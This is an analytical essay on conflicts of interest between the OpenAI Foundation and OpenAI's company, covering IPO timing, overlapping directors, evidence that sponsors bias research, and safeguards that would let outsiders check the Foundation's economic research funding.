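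The date has since slipped. Altman reportedly told staff that week to expect an IPO within a year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). By the end of June the company was considering a delay to 2027 while Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told staff that the IPO would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, also gave 2027 as the date, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

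At the start of December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

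These dates make an IPO motive possible. Companies need months to prepare such a filing, so the people who sit on both boards almost certainly knew about it when the Foundation made its pledge. But the 12-day gap is weak evidence of that motive. The Foundation had already announced funding for jobs in March and promised more within weeks. A day picked at random between that announcement and 8 June would have had a 16% chance of falling in the last 12 days.

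The March announcement doesn't show that the Foundation acted independently of an IPO either. On the day the recapitalization closed in October 2025, Altman said an IPO was the company's most likely path. The Foundation has made every announcement since then with an IPO expected, so the timing alone can't show whether the IPO was a reason for any of them.

We can't settle the matter by comparing the sums, because even a tiny benefit would have made the pledge worthwhile to shareholders. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 0.02% rise is worth $250 million, and nobody could trace a change that small to one announcement.

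Political pressure is another plausible explanation. On 10 June Anthropic, which went public later in the year, announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). That day President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. Altman had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold AI companies' shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to look generous even if neither had planned to sell shares.

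Board minutes, or an IPO prospectus that used the Foundation's grants to reassure investors, would be better evidence of the motive. If the Foundation spends the money steadily after the listing, the motive will matter less to the people it helps.

### When research costs the company money

Suppose the Foundation's research on taxes helped persuade Congress to raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 27%. For every $100 of profit before tax, the company would keep $73 instead of $79, or 7.6% less. If its share price fell by the same proportion, a stake worth $190 billion would lose about $14 billion, more than 50 times the pledge.

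A charity could still reasonably support that tax. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation may now own about 22% of the company. Each dollar of extra tax would then cost the Foundation 22 cents and the other shareholders 78 cents. If the tax did not discourage useful investment, a director who cared only about the Foundation's mission could accept it as long as the government's use of that dollar did as much good as 22 cents of grants. A director who also has duties to the company's shareholders must consider the other shareholders' 78 cents too.

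It is harder to predict which findings the company would welcome. Evidence of heavy job losses might lead to stricter regulation, but it might also convince investors that AI can replace expensive staff. The company itself has suggested higher taxes on capital. A sponsor in its position would probably most favor remedies funded by general taxation, and least favor a levy on AI companies or limits on how employers use AI products.

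Conflicts can also arise over whether the company or the Foundation pays. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have supported RAISE US with company money, while OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. If the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved it money.

A much larger example is the company's reported offer to give the US government 5% of its shares. The company hasn't said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. At the $852 billion valuation, 5% is worth $42.6 billion. If the company issued new shares, all shareholders would share the cost, and the Foundation would bear about $9.5 billion of it. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would lose $42.6 billion. The difference is 132 times the economic pledge.

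### Who sits on which board

The table lists the Foundation's directors and the business ties that Not For Private Gain identified in September, before Christiano joined.

| Director | Boards | Ties to OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | Runs the company; invests in some of its partners and suppliers |
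| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | None listed |
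| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Joined after the list appeared |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July. Quartz (2026) connected their appointments to the possible IPO, while the OpenAI Foundation also mentioned their philanthropic experience. Both explanations may be true, since people who run large financial companies understand public markets and often give money away.

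The attorneys general required that, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director serve only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment on 9 September met that condition seven weeks early, but *OpenAI Report Card* still called it the "bare minimum". Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit for such research. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

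However, he may do little to protect the economic program. He and Kolter both serve on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees AI models and has no stated role in research on jobs or taxes.

OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who know the company's plans can also use its resources for the Foundation's work. But recusal, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, works badly on this board. If all nine shared directors recused themselves from a decision on a grant to study AI taxes, only Kolter and Christiano would remain.

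### What an IPO would change

Listing the company would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which comes from its Class N stock. The greater risk is that the company changes its share structure to attract investors. The Foundation must approve in writing any new class of stock that can vote on directors and any charter change that harms its Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives as part of the IPO. Otherwise, directors who sit on both boards could request a change for the company and approve it for the Foundation without the public knowing why.

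Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation has kept control of a listed company. It owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors said they would leave after a dispute with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The episode shows that a foundation can keep its power over a publicly traded company. But the foundation used that power largely because of the company's commercial problems, so the case is little evidence of whether a foundation would accept a lower share price to benefit the public.

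A listing could also help people who want to hold OpenAI to its mission. Delaware lets shareholders who own enough of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public interest. For an unlisted company, the threshold is 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at OpenAI's target valuation. For a listed company, it is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A pension fund or a group of small investors could easily own $2 million of OpenAI stock.

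Going public would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares, though not immediately. After any agreed waiting period, a controlling shareholder can generally sell up to 1% of a listed company's shares every three months without registering the sale, or more if trading is heavy. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% would be $12.5 billion, 50 times the pledge. But the directors who sit on both boards would know unpublished facts about the company, so the Foundation would have to sell when its directors had no such information, or sell automatically under a plan set up in advance.

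If the company went public, it would have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before presenting the shares to investors. The prospectus would have to describe significant deals with directors and major shareholders. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, so those disclosures will attract attention. They might also reveal more about the free staff time and services the company gives the Foundation under an agreement that is not public. These rules would not require the Foundation to name its grantees any sooner.

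The IPO could also delay the publication of research. US law limits what a company and people closely connected to it can say while it is selling shares. Suppose that two weeks before the listing, the Foundation's own economists finished a report predicting heavy job losses. Lawyers might ask them to wait, in case investors took the report as a forecast by the company. That advice might be sensible, but outsiders could not tell whether the report was being delayed for legal reasons or suppressed.

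### The case for the present structure

The best defense of the Foundation is that its tie to the company is deliberate and lets it replace the company's directors or stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI first proposed turning the nonprofit into an ordinary charity, which would have made its researchers more independent but left it without these powers. Many of the Foundation's critics opposed that plan because they wanted the nonprofit to keep them.

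There is some evidence that the nonprofit uses it. Kolter testified in a 2026 trial that his committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and had met no resistance. A delay can cost the company sales, so the nonprofit does not always put revenue first.

The Foundation's directors also have a legal duty to its mission and the public, and regulators can act if they neglect it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the concessions ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Even after the 2025 settlement, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over AI safety in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

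Few other funders could do as much. Selling 1% of a $190 billion stake would raise $1.9 billion, almost four times what the ten foundations behind Humanity AI have promised for all their causes over five years. Other funders have interests too. Governments may dislike bad news about jobs, unions want to protect their members, and rival AI companies face the same taxes. It also seems fair to use wealth created by AI to pay for studying the harm AI does.

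These are good arguments for letting a nonprofit control the company and fund this research, but much weaker ones for having nearly the same people on both boards. The attorneys general required at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board and set no maximum. The Foundation could appoint five more such directors, including labor economists, and keep every power it has over the company.

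### How sponsors affect findings

Researchers have studied sponsorship most closely in medicine. In a 2017 review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies of drug and medical-device research and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did not generally use worse methods, so checking the methods would not have revealed the problem.

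The differences can be much larger when a product's safety is disputed. The table draws on work by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero on passive smoking, Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues on sugary drinks and weight, and Lenard Lesser and colleagues on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk.

| Research | Conclusion | With industry ties | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking | Not harmful | 94% | 13% |
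| Reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain | Not enough evidence of a link | 83% | 17% |
| Experiments on drinks and health | Unfavorable to the drink | 0% | 37% |

The last two rows rest on few papers, and companies may choose to fund products that are more likely to do well. But the tobacco gap is too large to dismiss. Most authors who called passive smoking harmless had links to the tobacco industry.

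A sponsor can also distort the evidence without changing any results. Erick Turner and colleagues compared US regulators' records of 74 registered antidepressant trials with what journals published about them. The regulators considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the regulators' figure was 51%.

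Employers' interests can also influence economists' research. Brian Fabo and colleagues compared studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Economists employed by central banks reported larger benefits than academics did, and the central bank economists who reported larger effects on output went on to have better careers. The Econ Lab could face a similar problem, because its staff would work for a foundation with billions of dollars at stake.

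None of these fields is a perfect guide. A drug company wants its product to work, but it is less clear what OpenAI wants research on wages to find. OpenAI also helped fund the Texas and Illinois cash trial, which had disappointing results. The greatest danger may be in which questions the Foundation chooses to fund. If it paid for ten honest trials of training and none of an AI tax, every paper could be accurate, but legislators would know far more about training, the remedy that costs OpenAI less.

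### Safeguards and how to check them

The Foundation could adopt each of the following without waiting for a new law.

| Safeguard | What the Foundation would promise | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rights | Grantees may publish without its approval | Read the standard grant contract |
| Preregistered plans | Researchers fix their main measures before they see results | Compare the dated plan with the paper |
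| Outside selection panels | People with no ties to the company rank the proposals | Compare the rankings with the grants |
| Open data | Other researchers can repeat the analysis | See whether an outside team has done so |
| Diversified holdings | The Foundation sells some OpenAI shares on a schedule | Read tax filings and, after an IPO, reports of share sales |

The wording of a publication clause matters. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues examined 456 plans for industry-sponsored medical trials that mentioned a publication agreement. In 86% of them, the sponsor had a right to review or even block the paper. A short review can protect confidential data, so the Foundation could allow itself 30 days to request only the removal of personal details. The same deadline should apply to its own staff, with an exception for IPO law, and the Foundation should have to announce when it uses that exception.

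Preregistration can make a large difference to what trials report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large, publicly funded heart-disease trials reported a significant benefit before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main measure in advance. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall. In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues found that registering a trial did little by itself, but that a detailed analysis plan reduced the signs of researchers picking favorable results.

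Only an outside panel, among these measures, protects the choice of research questions. But the panel is hardly independent if the Foundation can replace its members at will. Another institution, such as a national academy of sciences, could appoint them for fixed terms. If the panel ranked 40 proposals and the Foundation could afford 20, the Foundation could publish the ranking and explain every departure from it. Skipping one proposal on AI taxes would mean little, but skipping five in a row would suggest that the Foundation was avoiding the subject.

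The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows that research can be credible even when its sponsors have a stake in the results. The US government and the motor industry have typically shared its costs since 1980, while an independent board and outside scientists oversee the work. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had other researchers reanalyze the original data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the finding. This supported stricter rules for the companies that had helped pay for the reanalysis. The Foundation could create a similar body with other funders and give it several years of money in advance, so that an unwelcome report could not put the next payment at risk.

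Sharing data is harder for research on jobs, because payroll records can identify people. Researchers can still publish their code and let others run it on the original records in a secure government facility. Outsiders should look for an actual replication, since researchers who promise to share data "on request" often don't.

Selling shares would reduce the holding that creates the conflict. If the Foundation sold $5 billion of shares every quarter and the price held steady, it would sell about half of a $190 billion stake in under five years. A tax that cut OpenAI's value by 7.6% would then cost the Foundation about $7 billion on its remaining shares, instead of $14 billion on the full stake. If it put the proceeds into a wide range of investments, a general rise in corporate tax would still hurt them, but a levy on AI companies would hardly affect them. After an IPO, a shareholder with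 more than 10% must normally report each sale within two business days, so the public could follow the Foundation's sales almost as they happened.
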